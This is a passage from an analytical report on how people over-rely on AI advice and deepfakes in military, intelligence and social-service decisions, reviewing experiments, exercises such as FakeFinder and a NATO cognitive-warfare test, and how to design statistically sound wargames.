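Subjects changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. It was about 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the middle group knew enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

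The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. Someone who switched every time the advice corrected a mistake, and never otherwise, would have a high rate and perfect judgement. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 subjects answered both of the study's knowledge questions fully correctly. The evidence that knowledge helps is better among subjects who had done badly in practice, whose accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with their background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

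Less skilled subjects were also more likely to follow an AI's advice. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on that advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. Subjects followed a well-tested human more readily than a well-tested AI, but they preferred an AI still in testing to a human still in training, so they showed no general dislike of machines.

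### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This comparison group came from all nine countries, not just the United States.

| Measure | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
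| Answers changed after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice | About 8% | About 18% |
| Counted as refusing the AI's right answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues looked for errors only in the easier rounds, because in the harder ones part of the aeroplane was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice. The headline figures, 3.9 percent for the cadets and 9.0 percent for the comparison group, are easy to misread because they include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent. By either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as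 often.

The figures for refusing right advice are much less trustworthy. The paper reports counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the subject's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in 44 percent of them, would produce about 519 rounds with advice, and the paper analysed 516, so it seems to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having refused right advice. If so, the study can't support its conclusion that both groups refused right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

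Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, meaning that their trust came closer to what the adviser deserved. One piece of evidence is that cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. But the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to a label. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible where testing makes it more accurate, but a false label might mislead cadets more than civilians.

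The cadets may also have done better because they were good at recognising aeroplanes. The comparison group scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, so its members had little reason to stand by their first answers. The cadets' advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but neither predicted who would follow wrong advice, so it is unclear what protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest military training, including West Point's teaching on AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

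The cadets were volunteers from one course at one academy. About 12 minutes of survey questions earned them a tiny amount of course credit, and 45 percent of those invited took part. They had seconds to judge each picture but faced no danger, fatigue or competing work. The comparison group answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

For institutions, the study's most important limitation is that subjects in the easy rounds could check the advice by looking at the aeroplane, while a planner who receives a finished intelligence product normally has no picture to check. The hard rounds were closer to the planner's position, but the analysis of errors excluded them.

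### Decisions to shoot or strike

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), using a close replica of an AI system for military targeting. Their subjects were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the machine, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study.

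The result is good evidence that soldiers don't defer to a machine just because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence of whether they would catch its mistakes, because a preference for human sources doesn't show how many false targets they would approve. That preference is also worrying in cases like that of the Chinese ship, because soldiers may be more willing to act on a chatbot's claim when it has a human's name on it.

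Behaviour in a real war may differ, since people may take more care when they know that researchers are watching. When Schneier (2026) posted the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, a reader objected that Israeli operators in Gaza had reportedly approved suggestions from the AI system Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, however, think the early reports of such hasty approvals were probably wrong.

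In an Australian experiment, officer cadets seem to have ignored the machine altogether (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The 81 cadets played a gunner protecting troops on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those of an image-recognition system, in which a camera might be labelled correctly or as something else.

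Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. In one set of films, the cadets made far more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, shooting people who posed no threat. Correct labels did not measurably reduce those mistakes. The cadets could see the stranger for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, so they had reason to disregard the labels. With only 81 subjects, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

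Officers' behavior is a better guide to how much they rely on AI than their stated opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The officers expressed more trust in systems that had non-lethal uses, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. But *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action that others can observe and measure. An officer who distrusts AI may still copy its answer at the end of a long shift.

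### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for public benefits. They gave each caseworker 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Thirty-one worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 percent.

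Caseworkers answered 49 percent of questions correctly on their own and 76 percent with chatbots that were at least 96 percent accurate. That was still well below what they would have scored by copying every suggestion. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hardest questions correctly.

On the 35 questions that allowed a comparison, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 38 percent to about 20 percent. On the easy questions, accuracy fell from 75 percent to about 30 percent, so people gave up answers they would probably have got right alone. The size of that second drop is uncertain because only four questions were easy.

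The caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy. Someone who follows 70 percent of all advice indiscriminately will accept 70 of every 100 wrong suggestions and reject 30 of every 100 right ones. Urging that person to trust the chatbot less would lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more right ones, so they need a way to tell the two apart.

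People in another experiment could tell correct AI suggestions from wrong ones, but not well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's suggestions adopted 77 percent of the correct ones and 61 percent of the wrong ones. This matters for any plan to have staff review only a model's low-confidence cases, because its suggestions are most often wrong in those cases.

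### Explanations, stated confidence and time pressure

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that the fluent and potentially persuasive prose of language models may make automation bias worse. Asking a model for an explanation is not a reliable remedy, because it can justify a false claim as smoothly as a true one. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations raised people's trust in right and wrong suggestions alike. Showing sources instead made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

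That finding makes the Israeli result less reassuring. Extra detail made soldiers as willing to act on intelligence from the machine as on intelligence from a human officer. This is an improvement if the machine is about as accurate as the officer, but the same detail could also lead soldiers to accept a false target.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* also cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. But a warning like this only helps readers who see it, and an analyst may well delete it from the finished report.

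There is less evidence on time pressure. In the nine-country experiment, subjects changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time but also hid more of the aeroplane. Either change could explain the difference. The caseworkers had no comparable deadline, and they took about as long per question with a chatbot (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds). Officials partly blamed the missed checks before the Minab strike on people having to review targets for hours against a deadline, and none of these experiments tested those conditions.

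Long experience with a good system may make people less attentive. Pfaff repeats an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and others that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 reports and wary staff catch nine, so one gets through. If a better version makes one error in 100 reports but relaxed staff catch only a tenth of its errors, 0.9 errors per 100 reports still get through, almost as many as before.

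Feedback could keep staff alert, but it isn't always available. As Pfaff points out, someone can in principle check whether a vehicle the AI identified as a tank was one, and developers can retrain the model if it wasn't. But a forecast of an enemy's intentions may still be open to dispute after the event, and a plan can fail even if it was the best one available. Staff who use AI for such work may never find out how much they should have trusted it.

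### When people stop believing true reports

Once fakes are common, people begin to doubt everything they see on a screen, not just what AI produces. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that Bradley's staff had played pranks using deepfakes that an outsider probably could not have recognised. A US counter-intelligence official told the outlet, "Every source of information will become increasingly suspect." Both were giving professional opinions and offered no measurements.

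A rise in the share of fakes can stop people from acting on genuine videos, even if they are no less competent and no more prejudiced against machines. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 100 videos, five of them fake, and its checkers judge 80 percent of fakes and 80 percent of genuine videos correctly. They accept 76 genuine videos and one fake, so an accepted video is almost 99 percent likely to be real. If 50 of the 100 are fake, the same checkers accept 40 genuine videos and 10 fakes, and the figure drops to 80 percent. A commander who requires 95 percent certainty can then no longer act on any single accepted video, although four out of five are real.

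Guilty parties can exploit this doubt, an advantage often called the liar's dividend. A government whose forces have shelled a clinic can dismiss genuine footage as AI-made without producing a fake. It needs only enough uncertainty to delay a response. Investigators can corroborate the footage with a second recording or a witness, but that takes time, and sometimes only one camera recorded the event.

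Refusing to believe good information also harms military operations. Bradley credited tightly coordinated intelligence and cyber support for the April rescue of a downed F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines. Such rescues depend on several units acting on shared information that changes by the minute. If each unit stopped to verify every update, the pilot might be captured before anyone arrived.

Chivvis and Kavanagh expected doubt to slow decisions at the top of government as well. In their Taiwan scenario, officials would have to weigh public anger about the video of the president's arrest against the possibility that China had fabricated it. Delay could leave the United States always reacting to its adversary. But they thought slower deliberation could be worthwhile if leaders used AI to question their assumptions and consider more options. These judgements came from a discussion among experts,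 so they describe plausible effects but don't measure their size.

Whether a delay helps depends on what decision-makers would otherwise do and what they lose by waiting. Pausing before boarding the Chinese ship did little harm and prevented a serious mistake, but a government that pauses over genuine footage of an invasion fleet could lose hours in which it might have moved its aircraft out of range. Chivvis and Kavanagh considered it reasonably likely that policymakers would discount suspected deepfakes altogether. Policymakers would then not have to check each video, but they would also ignore genuine footage they suspected was fake, including footage of the fleet.

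## How can a wargame measure the effect of corrupted information?

A wargame can measure the effect of corrupted information if the organisers run it many times, give a false report to a random half of the teams, and compare what the two halves do. The experiments on automation bias used the same logic, but they mostly tested one person at a time rather than a chain of people passing a report along.

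Real cases don't let us compare decisions made with and without the corrupted information. Nobody can rerun the week of the Chinese ship without the chatbot's claim to see whether aircraft would have taken off anyway. The publicly known cases are also a skewed sample. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) faced this problem in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* when they studied cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, where decisions are rare and highly classified and case studies tend to cover whatever has become public. With AI-assisted intelligence, a false claim that an analyst deletes early never reaches the press, but one that nearly causes a boarding may leak. We therefore can't tell from published cases how often staff catch such errors.

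*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends games for studying rare events and topics where evidence is hard to observe. Tecott's review of the article (*Article Review 157*, 2022) adds that games are expensive and a poor choice where real data are readily available. An agency that wants to know how often its chatbot misquotes documents should check a few hundred old reports, but it needs a game to find out what its staff would do with a misquotation.

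### What each kind of exercise can show

Tabletop exercises are good for finding gaps in roles and procedures. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes basic exercises, in which players discuss a fixed scenario, from advanced ones, in which a facilitator keeps changing the scenario with written messages or simulated phone calls. Suppose the facilitator tells a police force that a summary in that morning's briefing was false, and asks who will phone the armed unit. If three people each name somebody else, the force has found a gap in one afternoon, without any statistics. But people who say in a discussion that they would check a source may not do so on a busy night.

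In what FEMA calls a functional exercise, staff do their own jobs in real time while a separate team feeds them events, and only the movement of vehicles and crews is simulated. Organisers could send a railway control room a fake picture of a broken bridge and time the response, but a single run would show only how one control room responded on one occasion.

Free-play wargames reveal paths for corrupted information that the designers did not plan. Players choose their own actions, an opposing team responds, and adjudicators decide what happens. A team that receives a false report about a harbour might ask an ally to confirm it, and the ally might paraphrase the report and send it back, creating circular reporting. However, players can only discover paths that someone in the game thinks of. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz's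 remark that games at the US Naval War College had anticipated everything in the Pacific war except the kamikaze attacks. Nimitz overstated how much the games anticipated, but the exception illustrates this limit.

A free-play game can also change minds. *Proud Prophet*, a 1983 American game, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, it helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. But such a game cannot isolate a cause. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, point out that organisers generally play these games only once, so they have nothing to compare the outcome with. If the one team that received a false report orders a strike, organisers cannot tell whether the report caused the order or an aggressive commander would have given it anyway.

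An experimental wargame gives teams the same scenario with one detail changed, then compares their decisions. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) is a small example. It asked 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams, to respond after a hostile state shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a drone, and three that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. All three teams told of the deaths planned airstrikes, while none of the drone teams did. Because the scenario was otherwise the same and participants were assigned to teams at random, the loss of the crew is the most likely explanation for the difference.

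Rautenbach wants governments to fund games of this kind on AI and nuclear weapons, arguing that AI may do more harm by changing how information flows and how confident people are than by launching weapons itself. Simpler rules would allow dozens or hundreds more playthroughs than a traditional game. Compton and colleagues, of the Naval War College, object that anyone who seeks quantitative rigour in a wargame has misunderstood the method. Their objection is strong against using games to forecast who would win a war, because a game's outcome depends on guesses about untested weapons, but much weaker against counting how many teams noticed a false sentence. They hold that the value of a game lies in what people do when something unexpected happens, and organisers can count those responses.

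### A game about a harbour

Suppose an army wants to know whether one false AI summary can cause a strike. Each team has five players: two analysts, two planners and a commander. They sit in separate rooms and communicate only in writing, because players around one table would share all the evidence at once instead of passing it from one person to the next. The commander has two hours to decide whether to strike a harbour town, send a reconnaissance drone, reroute aircraft or wait. The right choice depends on whether an air-defence battery has moved into the harbour.

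The analysts receive a dozen documents and an AI summary. The documents include a hazy satellite image of some long vehicles and the transcript of a phone call in which a man repeats what his cousin said about rockets. The control teams' summary accurately describes unidentified vehicles and a second-hand rumour. The misled teams' summary differs in one sentence, which says that the image and the call confirm an air-defence battery. Both versions have the same length, layout and AI label, so a difference in behaviour can't come from having an extra page to read. Schneider and colleagues similarly gave every team in their game a handout about its ability to attack the enemy's nuclear command system and another about its own system's weakness, even when a handout only reported that the team had no such ability or weakness.

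This version tests resistance to hallucination, because the documents contradict the false sentence. To test resistance to forgery, the organisers would have to doctor the satellite image itself. Teams that do well on one test might not do well on the other.

Each team also gets a surprising but true report, for example that the enemy's coastal radar has been off since dawn. A team that rejects both this report and the false summary has shown general suspicion rather than good judgement.

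The organisers randomly assign teams to the two versions, and software sends the documents to each player's screen, so the facilitators don't know which version a team has and can't give hints. After 80 minutes, the analysts in every team receive a clear photograph showing that the vehicles are mobile cranes. Teams that believed the summary then have 40 minutes to correct their mistake, unless the commander has already ordered the strike.

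To keep teams comparable, Schneider and colleagues left out both an opponent who responds and an adjudicator who decides what the strike hits. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a different method in a two-stage game about a crisis near Taiwan. The second stage began with the president using a new AI-enabled weapon and a misfire causing Chinese casualties, whatever the players had recommended about the weapon. Because of such control, nobody sees how an error grows once the other side reacts.

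The organisers then record five things.

A team counts as having noticed the falsehood if anyone writes, before the order, that the claim about the battery may be wrong. Two readers judge this from the messages without knowing which version of the summary the team received. Control teams receive an accurate summary, so any doubts they raise about it count as false alarms.

**Tracing.** The software logs who opened each document and when. These logs show whether an analyst, a planner or the commander traced the error to its source. A complete trace also identifies everyone who had received the claim.

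**Time to correction** runs from the arrival of the photograph until the commander learns what it shows. It is better to report the share of teams that had made the correction after 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes than an average, which leaves out teams that never pass the correction on. If three of ten misled teams take 20 minutes and the other seven never pass it on, the average is 20 minutes even though most teams failed to correct the error.

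**Confidence.** At each handover, every player privately writes down how likely they think it is that the battery is there. If the analysts say 60 percent, the planners 75 and the commander 90, with no new evidence between handovers, the organisers have measured uncertainty absorption directly. Asking for a number may make players reconsider the claim, so the form should also ask about several other claims, and both groups should fill it in.

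The commander gives an order by choosing from the fixed list and explains the choice in a few sentences. Schneider and colleagues also combined a preset list of 16 actions with a written plan and individual surveys, which helped them work out why teams acted as they did.

Before the first game, the organisers should commit in writing to one main outcome, in this case whether the commander orders a strike. If they test five independent measures at the usual 5 percent threshold and there is no real effect, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant is about 23 percent, and they may be tempted to build the report around that one.

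This game measures the effect of a false summary, but not whether an AI label makes the falsehood more dangerous. To test that, the organisers would need two more groups that receive the same summaries under a human analyst's name.

### How many teams it takes

Suppose 20 teams play the game, and 6 of the 10 misled teams order a strike, compared with 2 of the 10 control teams. Even a gap this large could be due to chance.

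Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, assumes that the summary made no difference. The same eight teams would then have ordered a strike whichever version they received, and six of them were in the misled group only because of the random draw. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 teams out of 20, and 10,695 of them, or 8.5 percent, include six or more of the misled teams. An equally lopsided split in the other direction is just as likely, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 17 percent of the time (p = 0.17), compared with the usual threshold of 5 percent.

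This result would not show that the summary was harmless. The best estimate is still an increase of 40 percentage points in the strike rate, but the data are compatible with anything from roughly no effect to an increase of about 67 points. Even if the true rates were 60 and 20 percent, a game with 10 teams in each group would produce a significant result only about one time in four. Those significant results would exaggerate the effect, because with so few teams a gap must be at least 50 points to be significant.

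The five members of a team produced one order between them, so they count as one result. Counting players instead of teams would turn six teams out of 10 against two out of 10 into 30 people out of 50 against 10 out of 50. The p-value would then fall far below 0.001, even though nobody had run any extra games.

As Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Experiences with SIGNAL*, explain, researchers can estimate in advance how many games they need, and the number rises as the effect they are looking for gets smaller. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 60 percent, the usual approximation gives

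n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8))² ÷ 0.4² ≈ 22.3

or 23 teams in each condition after rounding up. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold, the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection, and the 0.4 inside the first root is the average of the two strike rates. The approximation is slightly optimistic for small samples. With Fisher's test, 23 teams a side give about a 73 percent chance, and it takes about 28 to reach 80.

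| Strike rate among misled teams, if 20% of control teams strike | Teams needed in each condition | Players in all, at five per team |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23 | 230 |
| 50% | 39 | 390 |
| 40% | 82 | 820 |
| 30% | 294 | 2,940 |

The top row is feasible. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams and varied both the accuracy of the AI weapon and the training of its crew. Every team counted in both comparisons, so each comparison had about 24 teams per side, assuming an even split. Schneider and colleagues took two years and 11 venues to recruit 580 players in 115 teams, or about 29 teams for each of their four conditions. The bottom row is not feasible for games with experienced staff, but a falsehood that causes one more wrong strike in every ten crises would still matter a great deal.

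Fewer teams are needed when the result is very clear. With seven teams, which Lin-Greenberg considered too few for statistics, a split of three out of three against none out of four has a p-value of about 0.03 by Fisher's exact test. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), a later version of the study, checked the findings with a survey experiment, which can reach far more people but leaves out the discussion between players.

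Another way to get a larger sample is to move the game online. SIGNAL, a three-player nuclear-crisis game from Sandia National Laboratories and its partners, runs in a web browser and uses fixed rules instead of adjudicators. Whetzel and colleagues report that even with an audience in the thousands, players often waited several minutes because two others weren't online, and that most of the games recorded for research came from paid participants. Players also gave in-person events more time and attention. An online harbour game could fill the lower rows of the table, but its players probably wouldn't be intelligence analysts.

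### Would real staff behave the same way?

Players who know that a game is about AI will look for false information, which would make teams seem more robust than they are. To limit this, organisers can describe the exercise as a harbour crisis, place the false sentence among many true ones, and ask players afterwards what they thought the test was about. They can't hide everything, because volunteers have to consent, and a consent form that mentions possible inaccuracies is a warning. Both groups get that warning, so it doesn't create a false difference between them, though it may reduce the effect that the game is meant to measure.

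Some evidence suggests that players read more closely than busy officials might. In Schneider and colleagues' game, many teams' written responses discussed a port that appeared only in the briefing booklets and that no briefer had pointed out. A planner with 40 reports to read might have missed it.

The stakes of real decisions are harder to reproduce. By Tecott's account, Lin-Greenberg and colleagues propose that wargame data reflect the real world better than survey data do, and they ask others to test this. Rautenbach overstates the case by writing that scholars have found it to be true. The reasons behind the proposition are sensible: games absorb people for hours, can use experienced players, let them argue with one another and confront them with consequences. But games may still not be realistic enough. Tecott considers it a leap to assume that players would think as policymakers do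 when cities and millions of lives are at risk.

Both groups face the same unreal stakes, so the difference between their strike rates can be informative even if neither rate is realistic, but only if fear would affect both groups equally. A frightened commander might demand to see the satellite image, which would help the misled teams most, or might strike on the first alarming sentence. Nobody knows which reaction is more common. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a US national security magazine, games also give players a strong bias towards action. If that bias pushed the control teams' strike rate up to 70 percent, the false summary could add at most 30 percentage points.

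Volunteers can resemble the real decision-makers more closely in the harbour game than in games about presidents. Of the 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 56 percent were senior professionals, 18 percent were students or beginners, and only about one in six claimed nuclear expertise, so they were at best a rough stand-in for a national cabinet. The harbour game mainly needs analysts and planners, and an army has thousands of them. Recruiting people who already work together would still be wise, because five strangers haven't learned whose judgement to trust, and that trust may be what leads a team to accept a false report.

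### Who sets the trap, and who publishes the result?

The share of teams that notice a falsehood depends heavily on how hard it is to spot. Anyone can check whether a football match mentioned in an AI summary took place, but only an imagery specialist may notice that the summary has misidentified a blurred vehicle. A result such as "70 percent of teams caught the error" therefore reflects the difficulty of the error as much as the skill of the teams. Organisers can reduce this problem by writing several falsehoods of varying difficulty, modelled on real incidents, and assigning them at random, though they will need more teams to get a result for each one.

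An extreme trap is sometimes the right choice. Schneider and colleagues gave players a cyber weapon more effective than any likely to exist, reasoning that if it had no effect, weaker ones wouldn't either. The same approach would suit an army that hopes to show its staff are hard to fool, since a team that withstands an excellent forgery should also withstand a clumsy one. But if the excellent forgery fools the team, the army learns only what happens in the worst case.

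In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012) warns that the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor can also distort a wargame. He recalls a retired three-star officer who redesigned a game while it was under way and seriously damaged the results. The director can respond by explaining the likely harm and recording every imposed change, with its source, in the final report. Tecott notes that adjudicators often work under time pressure and out of sight, and sometimes steer a game in the direction they want. The harbour game has no adjudicators, which avoids this problem.

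A sponsor who has bought an AI system may want to hear that staff use it safely. Goldblum and Reddie warn that, in the worst case, a game's organisers could steer it towards results that justify the sponsor's programme. Selective publication can mislead even if every game is honest. Suppose 20 agencies each test a training course that has no effect, using a 5 percent significance threshold. On average, one will get a positive result by chance, and if only that agency publishes, the course will look effective.

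Goldblum, Reddie and their colleagues published the manual and design decisions for SIGNAL so that others could repeat or alter the experiment. An agency could go further by registering its plan with an outside body before the first game and promising to release the main result whatever it is. Armies and intelligence services have reason to resist, because an adversary could learn from a published failure rate which kind of falsehood works. They could withhold the falsehood planted in the game, which would be useless once future players had read about it, and still disclose how many teams played, what the organisers measured and how large the effect was.

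## What have exercises with officers and officials found?

In several exercises, officers and officials acted on false or doubtful AI output despite having reason to question it. Most of these exercises were single sessions with a handful of players and no comparison group, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The large nuclear-crisis experiment by Schneider and colleagues supports firmer conclusions, but its organisers did not plant any false reports.

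### A team that doubted its detector

Deepfake Incident Response is a tabletop exercise about software that judges whether a video is a deepfake. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for the CIA and other US agencies, designed it with the law firm Luminos.Law and first ran it with groups from the intelligence agencies. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first session for the Department of Defense, held at the National Defense University in September 2023. The players were master's students, typically lieutenant colonels, colonels and civilians of similar rank.

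For more than 90 minutes, they played a US intelligence agency team that handles failures of AI tools. The seven roles included a data scientist, a senior analyst, a lawyer and a deputy director. In the scenario, the agency's analysts had used a tool called FakeFinder to check a video with grave implications for an international crisis. The session opened with a complaint from a character who had run his own videos through FakeFinder and concluded that it was defective. The moderator then introduced new developments that raised the stakes, until the team faced an imminent Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

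Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, who had worked in Air Force intelligence for 20 years and played the senior analyst, distrusted FakeFinder from the start. Pagano-Wallace tried to keep the team's stated confidence in the video at medium or low, to give human analysts time to check it and to make the deputy director less certain it was real. As the invasion drew closer, the players worried more about the risk of withholding the video. They argued over how to word their confidence, then sent the intelligence forward. They were wrong, and the president's senior adviser rebuked them sharply.

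The team knew that the detector was unreliable, since the exercise began with that problem. But this was only a reason to give the detector's verdict less weight, and the players still had no independent evidence about the video. The approaching invasion made it more harmful to withhold a true warning, but it did not make this warning more likely to be true. Sending the video with a low-confidence label might have been a sensible compromise, provided that the label was still attached when the video reached the president.

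The players also disagreed about blame. Pagano-Wallace wanted others to see the episode as "a tool failure and not an intelligence failure", which meant shifting responsibility from the analysts to the data scientist. Commander Hermie Mendoza, who played the deputy director, favoured admitting the failure openly and thought that looking for culprits would distract the team from finding the cause and repairing the tool. Some friction was inevitable because the designers had given the players conflicting roles. Such disagreement would matter in a real agency too, because a data scientist who expects to be blamed has a reason to defend the tool while others are still deciding whether to trust it.

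Pagano-Wallace thought the team was slow partly because its members came from different seminars and did not know one another. Colleagues in a real agency might decide faster, though they might also be quicker to believe someone they know.

The evidence consists mainly of two players' recollections of one session. Brennan and colleagues never state outright that the video was fake, although the deputy director's certainty that it was real and the team's eventual error strongly imply it. They also don't say whether a team that withheld the video would have fared better, or how the earlier groups from the intelligence agencies decided. The session helps show what people argue about when they begin to doubt a tool they trusted, but it is weak evidence of how often a team would make the same choice.

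### The real test behind FakeFinder

The FakeFinder in the exercise was fictional, but In-Q-Tel took the name and the flaw from real open-source software. The real FakeFinder combines six detectors that outside teams built for public competitions. Slides published by the Philadelphia Fed (2022) report that the individual detectors were 60 to 100 percent accurate, depending on the set of videos.

In-Q-Tel audited the software in 2021. According to Brennen and Ashley's *AI Assurance*, the audit team labelled a small sample of videos by the apparent race and sex of the people in them, and the law firm tested two of the six detectors for differences between the groups. One detector, NTech, wrongly flagged genuine videos of East Asian faces as fake about 6.4 times as often as genuine videos of white faces. How serious this was also depends on the underlying error rates. If the detector wrongly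 flagged 1 in 100 genuine videos of white faces, it would wrongly flag about 6 in 100 of East Asian faces, but if it flagged 10 in 100 of white faces, it would flag about 64 in 100 of East Asian faces.

The other detector, Selimsef, also made more mistakes with non-white faces, and its accuracy dropped sharply on videos it had not been trained on. Brennen and Ashley acknowledge that labelling people by appearance may have introduced a bias of its own, and recommend testing the remaining four detectors.

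In a crisis over Taiwan, most of the people in any footage would probably be East Asian, so an agency that relied on NTech could dismiss real footage of an invasion force. The team in the exercise seems to have made the opposite mistake and accepted a fake. The sixfold figure therefore doesn't explain the team's mistake, although it does explain why the designers chose this flaw.

Later research suggests that other detectors share this weakness. CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025) reports that Australian and South Korean researchers tested 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. TranSpread's *Fairness or folly* (2026) cites recent studies in which detectors still disproportionately flagged genuine videos of darker-skinned people as fake.

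In-Q-Tel wrote its exercise about a defective tool rather than an attack on one, and the record of past failures supports that choice. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports figures from a review of 169 AI failures that became public between 1988 and 2021, 95 percent of which involved no attacker. Public reports probably undercount attacks, since successful attackers try to stay hidden and victims may not disclose what happened. Even so, an agency that rehearses only for sabotage would be preparing for the rarer kind of failure in that review.

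### A fake news video and an order to attack

A NATO experiment in late 2025 concerned cognitive warfare, which means trying to influence how an opponent thinks and decides. It produced the most alarming result of any of these exercises, if the one published account is right. Rauschenbach gives that account in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* on behalf of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection and made the fakes for the experiment.

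The players were experienced planners at the operational level, between government strategy and the fighting of individual units. They received what the organisers called "Good AI" (trusted analytical tools and data) and "Bad AI" (hostile analytical tools and deepfakes). Detailed, verified reports indicated that a fictional region posed no imminent threat, but the planners ordered military action there. Rauschenbach writes that they repeatedly ignored accurate reporting in favour of a single fabricated news video containing disinformation about the region.

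This would be a worse failure than the one over the Chinese ship, where officials stopped once they had reread the original intelligence. The planners in the experiment followed the fake even though they already had accurate reports in front of them.

But Rauschenbach does not say how many players or teams took part, how many supported the order, or how long they had to decide. Rauschenbach also does not mention a group that received the reports without the video. Wargame players tend to favour action, so some of these planners might have attacked without the video. Even a comparison with a group that had received no "Bad AI" would not isolate the video's effect, because the planners also had the hostile analytical tools.

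Another, more charitable explanation for the order may be that the planners thought the situation had changed. This would have been reasonable if the reports described the morning and the video appeared to be an afternoon broadcast. The planners should then have asked for confirmation before attacking, but Rauschenbach does not say whether the game allowed this.

Rauschenbach blames the combination of deepfakes and time pressure, but their effects can't be separated without a version of the experiment in which the planners had more time. There is even less support for the recommendation to build automated detection into every level of command. Nobody in the published account used a detector, so there is no evidence from the experiment that one would have helped, and Reality Defender would profit if NATO bought such a system. The team with FakeFinder sent bad intelligence forward even though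 it had a detector.

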